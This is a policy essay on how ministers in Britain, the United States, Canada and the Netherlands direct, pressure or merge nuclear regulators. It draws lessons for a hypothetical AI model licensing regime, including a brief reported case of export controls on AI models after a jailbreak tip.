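| Policy rule: ministers set how the regulator must weigh interests or read the law | The facts of each case, and exceptions for unusual ones | The threshold in the rule happens to fit one pending application |
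| General direction: ministers order the regulator to use its powers in a certain way | Individual cases, within the order | Ministers issue it while a disputed application is pending |
| Direction in a single case: ministers order a particular result | Only how to carry out the order | The regulator's own assessment points the other way |
| Annulment: ministers cancel a decision | A new decision on the same application | Ministers give commercial reasons for overturning a safety decision |

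A minister's influence over a regulator depends only partly on what is legally binding. A steer is advice, but a regulator will take it more seriously if the minister who wrote it also controls its budget. A deadline has little effect if nothing happens when the regulator misses it. It becomes much more effective if the law treats undecided applications as approved once the deadline passes.

### Britain's steer, letter and promised duty

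Britain has mostly relied on the weaker instruments. In November 2025 a taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton concluded that nuclear regulation was too cautious and too fragmented, and made 47 recommendations. Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, responded that month with the *Prime Minister's strategic steer to the nuclear sector* (2025). He told regulators to treat time as a risk in its own right and to avoid reopening past decisions. If they judged that a further safeguard would bring only a marginal benefit, they were to record that judgement and move on.

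Starmer also said that individual regulatory decisions should stay independent. But the annex to the steer names projects, including a possible 20-year extension for the Sizewell B reactor "where demonstrably safe" and the completion of two new plants as soon as possible. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has to make safety decisions about all of them. Its inspectors can still refuse approval, but they know the Prime Minister hopes they will grant it.

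Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, followed with an open letter on 13 March 2026, the UK government's *Chancellor letter to nuclear regulators and industry* (2026). She gave regulators and companies six months to explain how they would speed up the nuclear programme while keeping it safe, and how much time and money they expected to save. She also asked them to consider whether the "location or mandate" of the people who judge risk should change. This is an ordinary management question for a company, but at the ONR it concerns the chief inspector, whose role Parliament created to keep such judgements away from ministers.

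The letter had no legal force, but the government offered financial benefits in return for the changes it wanted. *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), a UK government policy paper published the same day, promised better pay for regulators' specialist staff and a charging system that would let the ONR keep surpluses, provided the regulator changed its culture. The ONR needs both in order to recruit, so ignoring the letter would make hiring harder.

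John Healey was Chancellor by the time the replies were published in September. Mike Finnerty, the ONR's chief executive and chief inspector, listed new guidance for shorter safety cases, a review of the ONR's processes and a more flexible way of assessing reactor designs, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026). These change how the ONR works, and Finnerty said it would remain "unwavering on safety". The Environment Agency, which issues environmental permits for nuclear sites in England, warned that it would need enough nuclear experts to make its own reforms.

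Reeves also announced a "secondary mandate" for the ONR to support growth, energy and national security. The policy paper describes it inconsistently, as an objective to "further the delivery" of the government's goals in the summary but only as "the ability to consider" them in the main text. If two cooling systems were equally safe but one would let a reactor open a year earlier, a regulator with the ability to consider growth would be allowed to choose the faster one. A regulator with a duty to further growth would need a good reason not to, and the developer could sue if the regulator had none.

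Even a duty that ranks below safety could change safety decisions. British law requires a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. If inspectors may count the national benefit lost through a later opening as part of a measure's cost, the law would no longer require some measures that it requires today.

### The government's case and the lawyers' objection

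The government argues that a regulator concerned only with safety cannot see the harm done by delay. An inspector who approves a dangerous reactor will face a public inquiry, but nobody investigates one whose caution keeps a country burning gas for another two years. Ministers also say that the ONR's caution has grown without making people safer. They point to its target of 0.02 millisieverts for the radiation dose that a nuclear site gives a member of the public, which is less than 1% of the 2.6 millisieverts that the average person in Britain receives each year from all sources. This comparison is a fair reason to question expensive measures that reduce doses further, but it doesn't show that cheap ones are a waste.

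39 Essex Chambers' *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026), by a set of barristers, discusses how far strategic direction may lawfully influence a regulator's discretion. A regulator has to decide cases on grounds that its statute allows. If an inspector accepted a weaker design because the Prime Minister wanted speed, someone living near the site could ask a court to cancel the approval, so the direction could cause some of the delay it was meant to prevent. The barristers expect challengers to look for a visible shift in the ONR's culture or thresholds, though they note that judges usually defer to regulators on technical matters.

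A secondary duty would remove part of this legal risk, because the ONR could then lawfully consider growth. It would not address the barristers' other objection, that caution is a founding principle of nuclear law and ministers are wrong to treat it mainly as inefficiency. The government also plans to extend its recent reforms of judicial review to nuclear site licensing. Opponents would have less time and fewer chances to challenge the ONR's decisions, even as ministers gained more influence over them.

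The Nuclear Regulation Bill is meant to carry out the taskforce's recommendations, according to White & Case's *What proposed reforms could mean for new nuclear in the UK* (2026), but ministers do not appear to have introduced it by early December. At that time, Wes Streeting, the Defence Secretary, was still referring to future legislative changes, according to UA.News' *Ministry of Defence begins implementing Fingleton Review recommendations*.

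Two other bills are easy to confuse with it. The UK Parliament's *Energy Independence Bill* (2026), introduced on 4 November, covers radioactive waste and several energy bodies, but its long title does not mention the ONR. The Regulating for Growth Bill would strengthen the growth duty of certain regulators. The law firm Osborne Clarke gives the Health and Safety Executive as an example.

No new statute has changed the ONR's legal purposes since the steer, but its practice is already changing. In response to the review, it has published a policy on how inspectors should use examples of good practice from elsewhere. Progress has been slower on matters that ministers control. Wangmo (2026) reports in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations by the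 end of September, with a promised clarification of how to define risk more than 90 days late.

### Deadlines and White House review in the United States

President Trump went further in 2025 with an executive order, which is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. Earlier presidents had largely left independent agencies out of White House review of regulations. The order, dated 18 February, required these agencies to send significant draft rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the White House budget office, before publishing them. It also forbade officials to advance an interpretation of the law that contradicted the president's or the attorney general's.

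This review covers rules, not individual licences, but a rule can settle an issue for every later licence. For instance, if the White House persuades the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to require fewer guards at small reactors, no applicant needs to ask for an exception.

An executive order of 23 May 2025 called for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to make a final decision within 18 months on any application to build and operate a new reactor, and within 12 months on an application to keep an existing one running. The NRC charges applicants by the hour, and the order required it to cap those fees to enforce the deadlines. Missing a deadline would therefore cost the agency money, but would not automatically approve the reactor.

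The same order told the NRC to rewrite its regulations and reconsider the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that every dose of radiation, however small, adds proportionately to the risk of cancer. The president was thus trying to change the scientific basis of the regulator's work as well as its pace. Britain's reforms do not change that model, which the UK government calls the best tool available.

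Reviews have become faster, but the May order is only part of the reason. In December 2025 NRC staff finished their safety review of TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming, about 18 months after accepting the application and well ahead of the original schedule. They had accepted it a year before Trump signed the order, and Congress had already told the NRC, in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, to work more efficiently and to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy. It is too early to tell whether faster reviews miss more problems, because serious reactor faults are rare and can take decades to appear.

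Some of the pressure on the NRC came outside published orders. E&E News reported in July 2025, citing people with knowledge of the meeting, that an official from Trump's cost-cutting team had told NRC leaders to expect to "rubber stamp" reactors already tested by the energy or defence departments. If the account is accurate, the remark mattered more to applicants than an 18-month limit, and the public learned of it only through a leak.

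The British government decided against the new statutory deadlines for environmental permits that the taskforce had recommended. It reasoned that an agency running out of time may reject a reasonable application that needs only a few more weeks. Ministers will instead be told when a permit is going to be late. This avoids hasty refusals, but ministers will also know when to press the agency for a decision.

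A deadline for an AI licensor would be more dangerous if missing it meant automatic approval. Evaluators might need extra time because a model behaved strangely in testing. A better rule would let the regulator pause the deadline when it finds a specified warning sign, provided it publishes the reason.

### Rules and directions that cover every case

The *Energy Act 2013* lets British ministers direct how the ONR carries out its functions, either generally or in a specific area. A direction can change an existing function but can't add a new one. The *Energy Act 2013 Explanatory Notes* (2013) give the example of ordering a review of the conditions attached to site licences. Under a separate power, ministers can give directions in the interests of national security, and these may add functions. Neither power allows them to direct a regulatory decision in a particular case.

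A general direction can still determine many cases. The government asked a panel to consider directing the ONR to treat risks at or below the "broadly acceptable" level as low enough, unless there are compelling reasons not to. The Health and Safety Executive puts this level at about a one in a million chance of death per year for an individual. Today an inspector can ask for a cheap improvement even when the risk is below that level, but under such a direction the inspector would first have to find a compelling reason.

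The strongest argument for allowing such directions is that they let elected ministers decide how much risk is acceptable. But a direction's timing matters as much as its content. Suppose a minister for AI directs the licensor to treat any model scoring below 20% on a test of bioweapons knowledge as acceptable. That would be a policy if the minister issued it a year before any application. But if a favoured company's model had scored 19% and was awaiting a decision, the same direction would come close to an order to approve that model, even though it named nobody.

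British ministers must lay before Parliament every direction they give the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), except some secret ones about single cases, and must report each year on their use of powers over it. The *Annual Report to Parliament* lists no directions in its 2020–21 and 2024–25 editions. Ministers do use less visible powers. For example, the ONR needs their consent to publish security guidance that touches on government policy, and they consented twice in 2020.

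The yearly lists may be incomplete, however. ONR's web page *Other agreements* includes a ministerial notice about sensitive nuclear information, dated 18 October 2024, that is missing from the powers listed as used in 2024–25. The date may be wrong, since the page attributes the notice to a department that closed in 2023. Either way, it would be hard to work out from the official record what ministers had told the regulator.

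Dutch ministers have a similar power. The general law on independent administrative bodies lets the responsible minister make policy rules about how a body carries out its tasks. The ministry publishes these rules, which can cover how to weigh competing interests, establish facts or interpret a statute. The body must follow them unless special circumstances would make the result disproportionate, so it has more freedom in unusual cases than it would under a strict direction.

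Canada's cabinet can issue binding directives to the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), but they must be of general application and concern broad policy matters. The government must publish each directive and present it to both houses of Parliament. The best-known one came during the dispute over the Chalk River reactor.

### Chalk River: a directive, then a statute

In late 2007, the CNSC refused to let the NRU reactor restart. The decision involved a trade-off between the risk of an accident and the harm to patients waiting for scans. Linda Keen, the CNSC's president, told members of Parliament that the chance of a fuel failure was about one in 1,000 years, compared with an international benchmark of one in a million. AECL, the operator, disputed her figures.

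On 10 December the cabinet issued a directive telling the CNSC to take account of the health of Canadians who relied on nuclear substances for medical treatment. This in effect gave the commission a secondary duty in the middle of a crisis. The directive did not name the reactor or order a restart, and the commission did not immediately change its position. The directive is probably the best example in favour of Britain's planned duty, because the CNSC's mandate had given it little reason to consider patients who would miss scans. If the directive had been in force a year earlier, the commission could have planned for a shortage before one began.

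Parliament ended the dispute within two days with its 120-day emergency law. The law allowed the reactor to run only if AECL, the operator, was satisfied that it was safe, so AECL's judgement replaced the regulator's on the disputed point. This was drastic, but it had advantages over a secret order. Members questioned the regulator and AECL in public before voting, and the law covered one reactor and one problem and expired on a fixed date.

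Gary Lunn, the minister responsible, then wrote to Keen on 27 December questioning her judgement and asking her to explain why she should remain president. Someone leaked the letter in January, and she lost the presidency a week later. The cabinet had used its formal power to give general instructions publicly, but Lunn put pressure on Keen in a letter that was not meant to be public.

### Deciding a single case

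British ministers can direct the ONR on a particular case only if they are satisfied that exceptional circumstances relating to national security justify it, and the direction must also serve nuclear security. An electricity shortage, however serious, would not qualify. The explanatory notes describe ministers responding to specific information about a threat. For example, if an intelligence agency learned of a planned attack on a site, ministers could order extra protection before the regulator had finished its own assessment.

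Ministers must normally show Parliament the text of such a direction. If publication would harm national security, they can instead lay a note stating that they gave a direction and when. Members would then know that ministers had overruled the regulator, but not why or at which site.

An AI licensor would need an even narrower exception. A government could claim that almost any powerful model is important for national security, either because its armed forces want to use it or because a rival country is building one. If the exception covered all national security matters, a minister could use it to approve the models that most needed independent scrutiny. A statute could limit the exception to orders that restrict a model or strengthen its protection, so ministers could never use it to approve a release.

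Dutch law gives ministers the strongest power in the table. Under the general law, a minister may annul a decision by an independent administrative body on the grounds that it conflicts with the law or the general interest. "General interest" is broad, but the minister must first consult the body and then give reasons that refer to what came up in the consultation. Annulment works better for blocking a licence than for granting one, because if the minister annuls a refusal, the applicant still has no licence and the regulator has to consider the application again.

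It is less certain how far these powers apply to the Dutch nuclear regulator, the ANVS. The general law allows a body's own statute to make exceptions, so the answer depends on the Nuclear Energy Act. A European directive on nuclear safety also requires countries to protect the regulator's decisions from undue influence. A minister who annulled the refusal of a reactor licence in order to secure electricity supplies would therefore have difficulty defending the annulment in court, even if Dutch law still gave the minister that power.

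### Acting on a product with no regulator in between

The US Department of Commerce needed none of these instruments when it placed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, because the minister could act on the company directly, without going through an independent body. Anthropic responded by disabling both models, probably because export rules can restrict access by foreign nationals as well as shipments abroad, and an AI company cannot easily check every user's nationality.

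The main advantage was that the department could act quickly on the tip about a jailbreak, without convening a commission or waiting for a hearing. If the flaw had let users obtain dangerous help, even a few days of delay could have mattered. An independent regulator would need an emergency power to act as quickly.

But the episode left outsiders little evidence for judging whether the decision was right. Export control law exempts the Commerce Department from the usual duties to publish a draft rule and invite comments. It also rules out ordinary court review, though a company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution. No statute defined how good a model's safeguards had to be, so Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, decided for himself. His department may have tested the safeguards carefully, but it published no assessment.

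With an independent licensor, the same tip would have gone to officials who had already examined the models and set conditions for their release. They could have suspended the licences, stated which condition the flaw broke and named the test that Anthropic had to pass. Anthropic and its competitors would then have known what standard applied to the next model. But a licensor alone would not have stopped Lutnick from using export controls. Unless Congress restricted that power in the licensing statute, a minister who disliked the regulator's decision could bypass the regulator.

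### A model that a minister wants approved in 30 days

Suppose a company applies on 1 March to release a new AI model. Early tests show that users can sometimes get past its safeguards against helping with biological weapons, and the licensor expects to need 90 days to find out how often. A foreign competitor is about to launch a similar model, so the minister wants approval by 31 March. Suppose also that each country has given its AI licensor the same legal protections as its nuclear regulator.

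In Britain, the minister could issue a general direction requiring a decision on every application within 30 days. Parliament would receive a copy, and members would notice the pending application. The licensor could comply by refusing the model on day 30, or by approving it only for a small group of tested users. An order to approve it would be unlawful, because competition from abroad is unrelated to protecting the model from theft or sabotage. A minister aware of this might prefer to send a letter about the importance of deciding quickly, or to mention next year's budget in a meeting. A freedom of information request might reveal the letter, but there would probably be no record of the remark.

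The Dutch minister could publish a policy rule telling the licensor to give weight to economic competition. If the licensor still refused to license the model, the minister could try to annul the refusal, but would have to consult the licensor and give reasons in writing. Anyone reading the reasons would see that evaluators had found a weakness and that the minister thought the general interest outweighed it. Even after an annulment, the model would need a new decision, which would be hard to obtain before 31 March.

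Canada's cabinet could direct the licensor to consider the economic benefits of AI, but it could not issue a directive about a single model. To be sure of approval within 30 days, the government would have to pass a law, as it did for Chalk River. That would leave the clearest record, since each member of Parliament would have voted for or against releasing the model with its known flaw. Few members would want their names attached to that vote, but a government with a majority might pass the law in a week.

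In the United States, the president could sign a public order setting a 30-day limit for all AI licences. He could also telephone the head of the licensor, who would know that the president can probably dismiss agency leaders at will. Federal law restricts such calls in formal hearings, where officials may not discuss the merits of a case privately with interested outsiders and must put any such conversation on the public record. In 1993, a federal appeals court held in a dispute over logging in spotted owl habitat that this ban covers the president and White House staff. It is doubtful whether the Supreme Court would agree today, and the ban would not apply if Congress let the licensor decide without a formal hearing.

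Every one of these ministers would therefore find a private conversation the easiest way to influence the regulator, and it is also the way the law does least to put on record. A licensing statute could require ministers and the regulator to log any contact about a pending application, including calls from advisers, and to publish the log with the decision. Some people would evade the requirement, but an official who received an improper call would have a legal reason to write it down.

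## Merging safety, security and radiation protection, or coordinating separate regulators

Ministers also decide how many regulators a company has to satisfy. At a nuclear site, regulators have to check the reactor's cooling, the guards, the uranium accounts, workers' radiation doses and the water the plant discharges. A government can give all these jobs to one body, or divide them among several and ask them to coordinate. The choice matters because a measure that helps with one job can hinder another. A locked steel door keeps intruders out of a control room but also slows down firefighters, and an inspector who thinks only about intruders may not notice the delay.

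Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands each merged several regulators, but all three left out some bodies that still have a say over the same sites. France's 2025 merger joined a regulator with its technical advisers, which raises different questions.

### Britain, 2007 to 2014

Before 2007 the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, which licensed reactors, was part of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's general workplace safety regulator. The Office for Civil Nuclear Security and the UK Safeguards Office were part of the Department of Trade and Industry, and the Department for Transport regulated radioactive loads on roads, railways and inland waterways. An operator sending spent fuel by train might have to deal with all of them.

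In 2007 the government moved the security and safeguards offices into the HSE, alongside the inspectorate. In April 2011 it turned the combined directorate into the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), at first an agency within the HSE, and added transport regulation that October. According to the UK Government's policy brief *Energy Act*, it wanted more consistent regulation and fewer points of contact for operators. It was also worried about recruitment, because decades of declining interest in nuclear power had left Britain short of trained inspectors. A separate body would have more freedom over its finances and terms of employment.

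After the staff were brought together, the energy secretary remained legally responsible for several functions, which the HSE carried out under written agreements. Parliament ended this arrangement with the Energy Act 2013, which gave the ONR five purposes of its own: nuclear safety, health and safety on nuclear sites, security, safeguards and transport. The ONR became a public corporation in April 2014, with roughly 500 staff. By then its safety and security inspectors had shared an employer for seven years. A government can therefore try out much of a merger before asking parliament for a statute, provided it accepts some untidy lines of responsibility in the meantime.

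Several regulators stayed outside the merger. The environment agencies of England, Scotland and Wales control radioactive discharges and waste disposal, and the HSE still has a role in conventional health and safety. The Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator (DNSR), part of the Ministry of Defence, oversees the military programme.

The merged body proved useful at the end of 2020, when Britain left Euratom, the European nuclear organisation that had inspected its civil nuclear material. The ONR took over as the national safeguards regulator and met all its international reporting deadlines. The IAEA told it that its first year had exceeded expectations. A small safeguards office might have found it harder to expand, though Britain also had several years to prepare.

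### The 2022 review of the ONR

The Energy Act 2013 required ministers to review how the new arrangements were working. An independent reviewer led the 2022 post-implementation review, with a team from the Department for Work and Pensions and the business department, which then handled energy policy. Between August 2021 and March 2022 they read documents, questioned the ONR at length and interviewed more than 40 outside stakeholders, all remotely because of the pandemic.

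They concluded that the ONR was meeting the Act's objectives and proposed no changes to its form or functions. They called its five purposes "mutually reinforcing", since the expertise that inspectors need for one also helps with the others. But they found that, fifteen years after the security office joined the safety inspectorate, teams with different purposes still sometimes worked in isolation from each other, which caused inefficiency both inside the ONR and for the companies it regulated. They recommended building on recent joint inspections of safety and security, and giving priority to a management project, due by 2025, to make the teams work together more.

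The way the review was set up gives some reason for caution. The Department for Work and Pensions sponsored the ONR, and the business department was responsible for nuclear policy. Their ministers agreed the terms of reference, their officials made up the team, and the team discussed its findings with both departments throughout. The departments were in effect helping to judge a body they had created. The criticism of silos suggests that the reviewer could still report problems, but such a team was unlikely to recommend breaking up the ONR.

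The review's method is a more serious limitation. The reviewers used interviews and documents to compare the ONR with the aims Parliament had set for it. They did not compare it with the separate offices that existed before 2007, for example by counting how often safety and security inspectors had given an operator contradictory instructions. The review is therefore good evidence that the ONR was working well in 2022, but weak evidence that the merger was the reason.

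### Sweden and the Netherlands

On 1 July 2008, Sweden merged its Nuclear Power Inspectorate and its Radiation Protection Authority into the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (SSM). The Inspectorate had regulated reactor safety, safeguards and the protection of nuclear sites. The Radiation Protection Authority had regulated radiation from any source, including reactors, hospital X-ray machines and sunbeds. Each had a little over 100 staff, and SSM had about 250 in its early years.

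The government wanted fewer state agencies as part of a general drive for efficiency, and expected a single body to supervise more effectively. The two agencies' work overlapped. Both inspected the same reactors, one mainly to prevent accidents and the other to limit doses and discharges in normal operation. They also reviewed the same plans for burying spent fuel. To estimate how much radioactive material will reach people, a radiation specialist needs an engineer's estimate of when a copper canister will leak.

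Swedish governments can organise agencies by ordinance, so the merger itself was legally simple. But the agencies had worked under separate statutes, one on nuclear activities and the other on radiation protection, and the merger left both in place. In 2011 an official inquiry proposed combining the two statutes in a single act. Parliament instead passed a new radiation protection act in 2018 and kept the nuclear one, so SSM still applies two laws. A merged agency can therefore operate for years without a single founding statute like the one Britain gave its merged regulator.

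The Swedish government still decides whether to permit a major new nuclear facility, after receiving SSM's assessment. Environmental courts examine the same projects under a different code, and the Work Environment Authority deals with ordinary workplace hazards.

Dutch responsibilities were more scattered. Officials in the Ministry of Economic Affairs prepared nuclear policy and licences, an inspectorate under the infrastructure ministry examined the reactors, and a team in a government agency that mainly served businesses handled radiation permits. The government brought them together as the ANVS on 1 January 2015, with a little over 100 staff. It argued that a small country should not spread scarce expertise so thinly, and it wanted a regulator that met international standards of independence. The ANVS had no independent status until 1 August 2017, when an amendment to the Nuclear Energy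 Act made it an independent administrative body.

The Dutch merger also left other inspectorates in place. The labour inspectorate protects workers exposed to radiation, the health inspectorate protects patients, and a separate regulator covers mines and gas wells. The merged regulator, the labour inspectorate and the health inspectorate can therefore all inspect a hospital with a radiotherapy department, and they have to coordinate by agreement.

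The IAEA organised teams of foreign regulators to review both countries. The team that visited Sweden in 2012 was broadly favourable, but asked for more consistent regulations and for attention to the national supply of nuclear expertise. A team visited the Netherlands in 2014, shortly before the merger, and supported the plan. IAEA reviewers returned in 2018 and found that the Dutch had acted on most of the earlier recommendations. Another team in 2023 was concerned about staffing for the government's planned new reactors.

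These visits are a useful outside check, but the host country invites the team, and the team compares a regulator with IAEA standards. As in Britain, nobody measured whether the merged agency did better than its predecessors would have done. The best argument for the Swedish and Dutch mergers is probably that they let small agencies share specialists. Two agencies of 100 people may each need a specialist in how radioactive material spreads through groundwater, and neither may have enough work to keep one busy. The argument weakens as agencies grow, because a regulator with 600 staff has enough work for its own specialists.

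### Fragmentation after the British merger

The 2022 reviewers saw no need to restructure British nuclear regulation, but *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) listed fragmented oversight first among five regulatory problems. A single project had to satisfy several regulators and none of them was in charge, so they could disagree, and the developer had to wait until they agreed.

Estimates of the number of regulators per project vary. Fingleton's summary mentions as many as six on a single defence project. According to 39 Essex Chambers, the government's briefing notes for the May 2026 King's Speech give up to six for a civil project and eight for a defence one. The counts may differ because only one includes bodies such as planning authorities.

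Both reviews could be right, because they had different scopes. The 2022 reviewers looked at the ONR, which already regulated safety, security, safeguards and transport. Fingleton looked at all the requirements a developer has to meet, including those of the environmental and defence regulators that the merger had left out. At sites that both the ONR and the DNSR regulate, a company has to comply with two nuclear safety regimes, often for the same piece of equipment. Some of these sites had informally agreed which regulator would lead, but most had not.

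Fingleton's evidence also has gaps. His team came from the energy and defence departments, and he took the government's commitment to nuclear power as given. To let people speak openly, he did not attribute responses or the evidence behind his case studies, so the examples are hard for outsiders to check. His remit excluded security and safeguards. Neither review is therefore a proper test of whether putting safety and security in the same body improved either.

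Some of the costs Fingleton blamed on regulation might also have arisen under a single regulator. At Hinkley Point C, a power station under construction in Somerset, the developer had to build a treatment plant to remove naturally occurring metals from groundwater before discharging it into the estuary. Fingleton put the added cost at about £60 million. A merged body applying the same environmental rules could easily have required the same treatment plant. A merger helps most when two regulators make incompatible demands, and much less when one of them makes an expensive demand that the law supports.

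### A lead regulator, a commission and a defence merger

A government that does not want to merge its regulators can ask one of them to coordinate the rest. Fingleton recommended this as an immediate measure, and the ONR now acts as lead regulator for nuclear fission. It is the developer's single point of contact on major projects that involve several regulators. It also convenes the heads of the six main regulatory bodies to choose priority projects and deal with disagreements early.

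Suppose the Environment Agency wants a finer filter on a ventilation stack to reduce discharges, but the ONR's inspectors expect that changing it will expose maintenance workers to higher doses of radiation. The lead regulator can bring both sets of officials together before the developer orders the equipment and ask for a joint answer by a certain date. But it can't order the Environment Agency to give way, since the agency's powers come from a different statute. Because the arrangement needs only administrative agreements, the government could introduce it quickly, but it may also fail in the hardest disputes.

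The model was the "G6", a group at Sellafield, a large site in Cumbria with ageing stores of nuclear waste. It brought the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the Environment Agency together with the operator, its public-sector owner and government officials. The group helped to speed up the removal of hazards and improve safety, according to the ONR's *Positive progress made on nuclear Taskforce recommendations to reduce regulatory complexity*. The ONR was a member, so it was partly judging its own work. Everyone at Sellafield also agreed that the old stores were dangerous and needed emptying urgently. Regulators may find it harder to cooperate over a new power station, which one of them might think should be refused.

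Fingleton proposed a Commission for Nuclear Regulation to settle disputes between regulators when coordination fails. It would have five full-time members, with the Chief Nuclear Inspector presiding and two new deputies, one for civil and one for defence matters. The existing regulators would continue their daily work, but the commission would hold the same powers in parallel and give final approval to the most important decisions. It could also issue guidance, decide planning appeals and direct regulators on how to handle a pending application. It would hear the different sides in public, except where national security required secrecy.

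The UK government accepted the idea in March 2026 but described a somewhat narrower body, which would resolve issues that individual regulators cannot agree on. Fingleton's commission could take over a major decision even if all the regulators agreed, which would make it close to a merger at the top. The body the government described would be more like a court of appeal, and regulators could avoid it by compromising.

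Fingleton's choice of chair is also awkward, because the Chief Nuclear Inspector runs the ONR, which would be a party to many of the disputes. In the ventilation example, the Environment Agency would have to argue its case before a panel led by the head of the ONR. Parliament could avoid this by requiring the chair to step aside when the ONR is a party, or by appointing a chair from outside the regulators.

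The third reform would merge the DNSR into the ONR. The government expects to pool scarce expertise and end double regulation, while keeping a "firewall" around secret information. The government was more cautious about radioactive discharges. Fingleton wanted to give the ONR powers over radioactive substances alongside the Environment Agency's, so that only one regulator would oversee them at each site. The government chose closer collaboration between the two and said it would consider changing their responsibilities later if that failed.

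### Progress by December 2026

| Reform | Government's timetable | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead regulator | In place by 31 March 2026 | Operating without a statute |
| Commission | Working fully by summer 2028 | Not yet created; needs an act of Parliament |
| Defence merger | First changes by autumn 2026, complete by the end of 2028 | Preparatory work; no sign of a completed legal change |

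The lead regulator is the only one of the three that exists. The heads of the regulators first met in early 2026 and agreed terms of reference. *Reforming nuclear regulation* (Innovation News Network, 2026), which gives the ONR's own account, reports that in September the ONR was still working to demonstrate practical benefits on real projects, so it is too early to say whether developers are getting decisions sooner. The Environment Agency has also put its nuclear strategy and regulatory work under one leadership, according to World Nuclear News.

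The commission depends on the Nuclear Regulation Bill, which has not yet been introduced. In June the energy minister Michael Shanks told Parliament in a written answer, *Nuclear Power* (2026), that the bill would come "when Parliamentary time allows". If ministers introduced it early in 2027 and Parliament took most of the year to pass it, they would have only about six months to appoint the members and write procedures before the summer 2028 deadline.

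The law firm Stephenson Harwood expects the same bill to formalise the defence merger. The government had promised final plans for the merger by autumn 2026, but in September the ONR was still describing it as a commitment. Around the beginning of December, the Defence Secretary, Wes Streeting, said his department had started on Fingleton's recommendations, but according to UA.News his example was a new defence contract rather than the merger. Wangmo reports wider delays, with departments having fallen behind even their own revised timetables.

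### Why agencies neglect some of their goals

The usual argument against mergers is that the merged regulator will neglect one function in favour of another. Economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom formalised this idea in 1991. They modelled a worker with two tasks that compete for the same time, one easy to measure and the other hard. If the employer rewards measured results strongly, the worker neglects the other task, even when the employer values both. The employer can respond by weakening the reward or by giving the two tasks to different people.

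Eric Biber, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, applied this reasoning to government in *Too Many Things to Do* (2009). He argued that an agency will systematically neglect a goal that is both hard to measure and in conflict with a more measurable one. A hard-to-measure goal may survive if pursuing it also helps the main mission, and a conflicting goal may survive if Congress can easily see when the agency fails to meet it.

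The US Forest Service, for example, had to supply timber and protect wildlife on the same land. Officials could report the volume of timber sold each year, and local sawmills complained quickly when it fell. Forest health had no equally simple annual measure, and an owl population might decline for years before anyone could prove that logging was responsible.

A merged nuclear regulator could have the same problem if it also wanted to show how quickly it approved reactors, because approvals are easier to count than the thefts that guards deterred. Safety and security are better matched. Both mostly involve preventing rare events, so neither produces impressive yearly results, and inspectors for both ask the operator to spend money on protection. Radiation protection in hospitals is more likely to be neglected. A body that regulates a handful of reactors and thousands of X-ray machines may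 send its best staff to the reactors, because a reactor problem brings calls from ministers and journalists. The British plan to give the ONR a duty towards growth would add another measurable goal, which could weaken all the others if Biber is right.

Biber did not think that splitting agencies always solves the problem. The forest still has to supply timber and shelter owls, so separation turns a conflict inside one agency into a dispute between two, and each may pursue its own goal too far. He considered other options, including letting a second agency comment on the first one's decisions or block them.

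### Regulators with other jobs, and the offshore drilling case

In *Structured to Fail?* (2017), Christopher Carrigan, a political scientist at George Washington University, compared American agencies using scores that the White House budget office gave federal programmes between 2002 and 2008. The scores came from a questionnaire on each programme's purpose, planning, management and results. Agencies that combined regulation with other work, such as providing a service or collecting revenue, scored lower on average than agencies that did only one or the other.

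The scores are an imperfect measure. Budget officials in a single administration assigned them, and Congress may give mixed mandates to agencies whose work is difficult anyway. Carrigan also studied agencies that combine regulation with other work, whereas a merged nuclear regulator would combine two kinds of regulation, safety and security. His result is therefore stronger evidence against asking a regulator to promote its industry than against putting safety and security inspectors in one office.

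He also studied the Minerals Management Service, which leased the American seabed to oil companies, inspected their rigs and collected the government's share of the proceeds. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and began the largest marine oil spill in American history. Critics argued that the agency had a strong reason not to slow drilling down, because it earned billions of dollars from it. The Interior Department responded by dividing the agency into three bodies, for leasing, safety and revenue.

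Carrigan thought this explanation was too simple. The revenue staff already worked in a separate division, largely in Colorado, and had little to do with the rigs. The agency's most notorious scandal, in which employees accepted gifts from oil companies and attended parties with them, happened in that division. He thought politics mattered more. Presidents, Congress and much of the public wanted more domestic oil, so a separate safety agency would have faced the same pressure to approve drilling.

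The evidence is mixed. Investigators found that some rig inspectors in Louisiana had also accepted gifts, so the problems were not confined to the revenue office. But the Gulf also had only about one inspector for every 50 offshore facilities, and splitting an agency does not by itself add inspectors. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the new safety bureau's restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its oversight. This supports Carrigan's doubts about reorganisation, though nobody knows how the old agency would have performed after such a disaster.

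He concludes that combining two jobs in one agency can mean that one suffers, but separating them makes coordination harder, especially when each job depends heavily on the other. The company leasing a deepwater site and the inspector assessing its well both need the same geological information. After a split, two agencies have to share that information and keep their decisions consistent.

### Do separate regulators check one another?

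The main reply to Fingleton is that overlap between regulators has a purpose. In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau compared government agencies to the duplicate parts that engineers put in aircraft. If two regulators each miss 10% of serious faults, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of serious faults (0.1 × 0.1) will get past both. A merger that removes the second check could then raise the share missed from 1% to 10%.

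The calculation depends on the mistakes being unrelated. Suppose both regulators miss 5% of faults for a shared reason, such as a misleading company report. If each regulator misses 10% of faults overall, it must independently miss about 5.3% of the remaining 95%. The chance that both miss a fault is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 5.3%, so adding the second regulator roughly halves the chance of missing a fault, whereas it would cut that chance by nine-tenths if the mistakes were unrelated.

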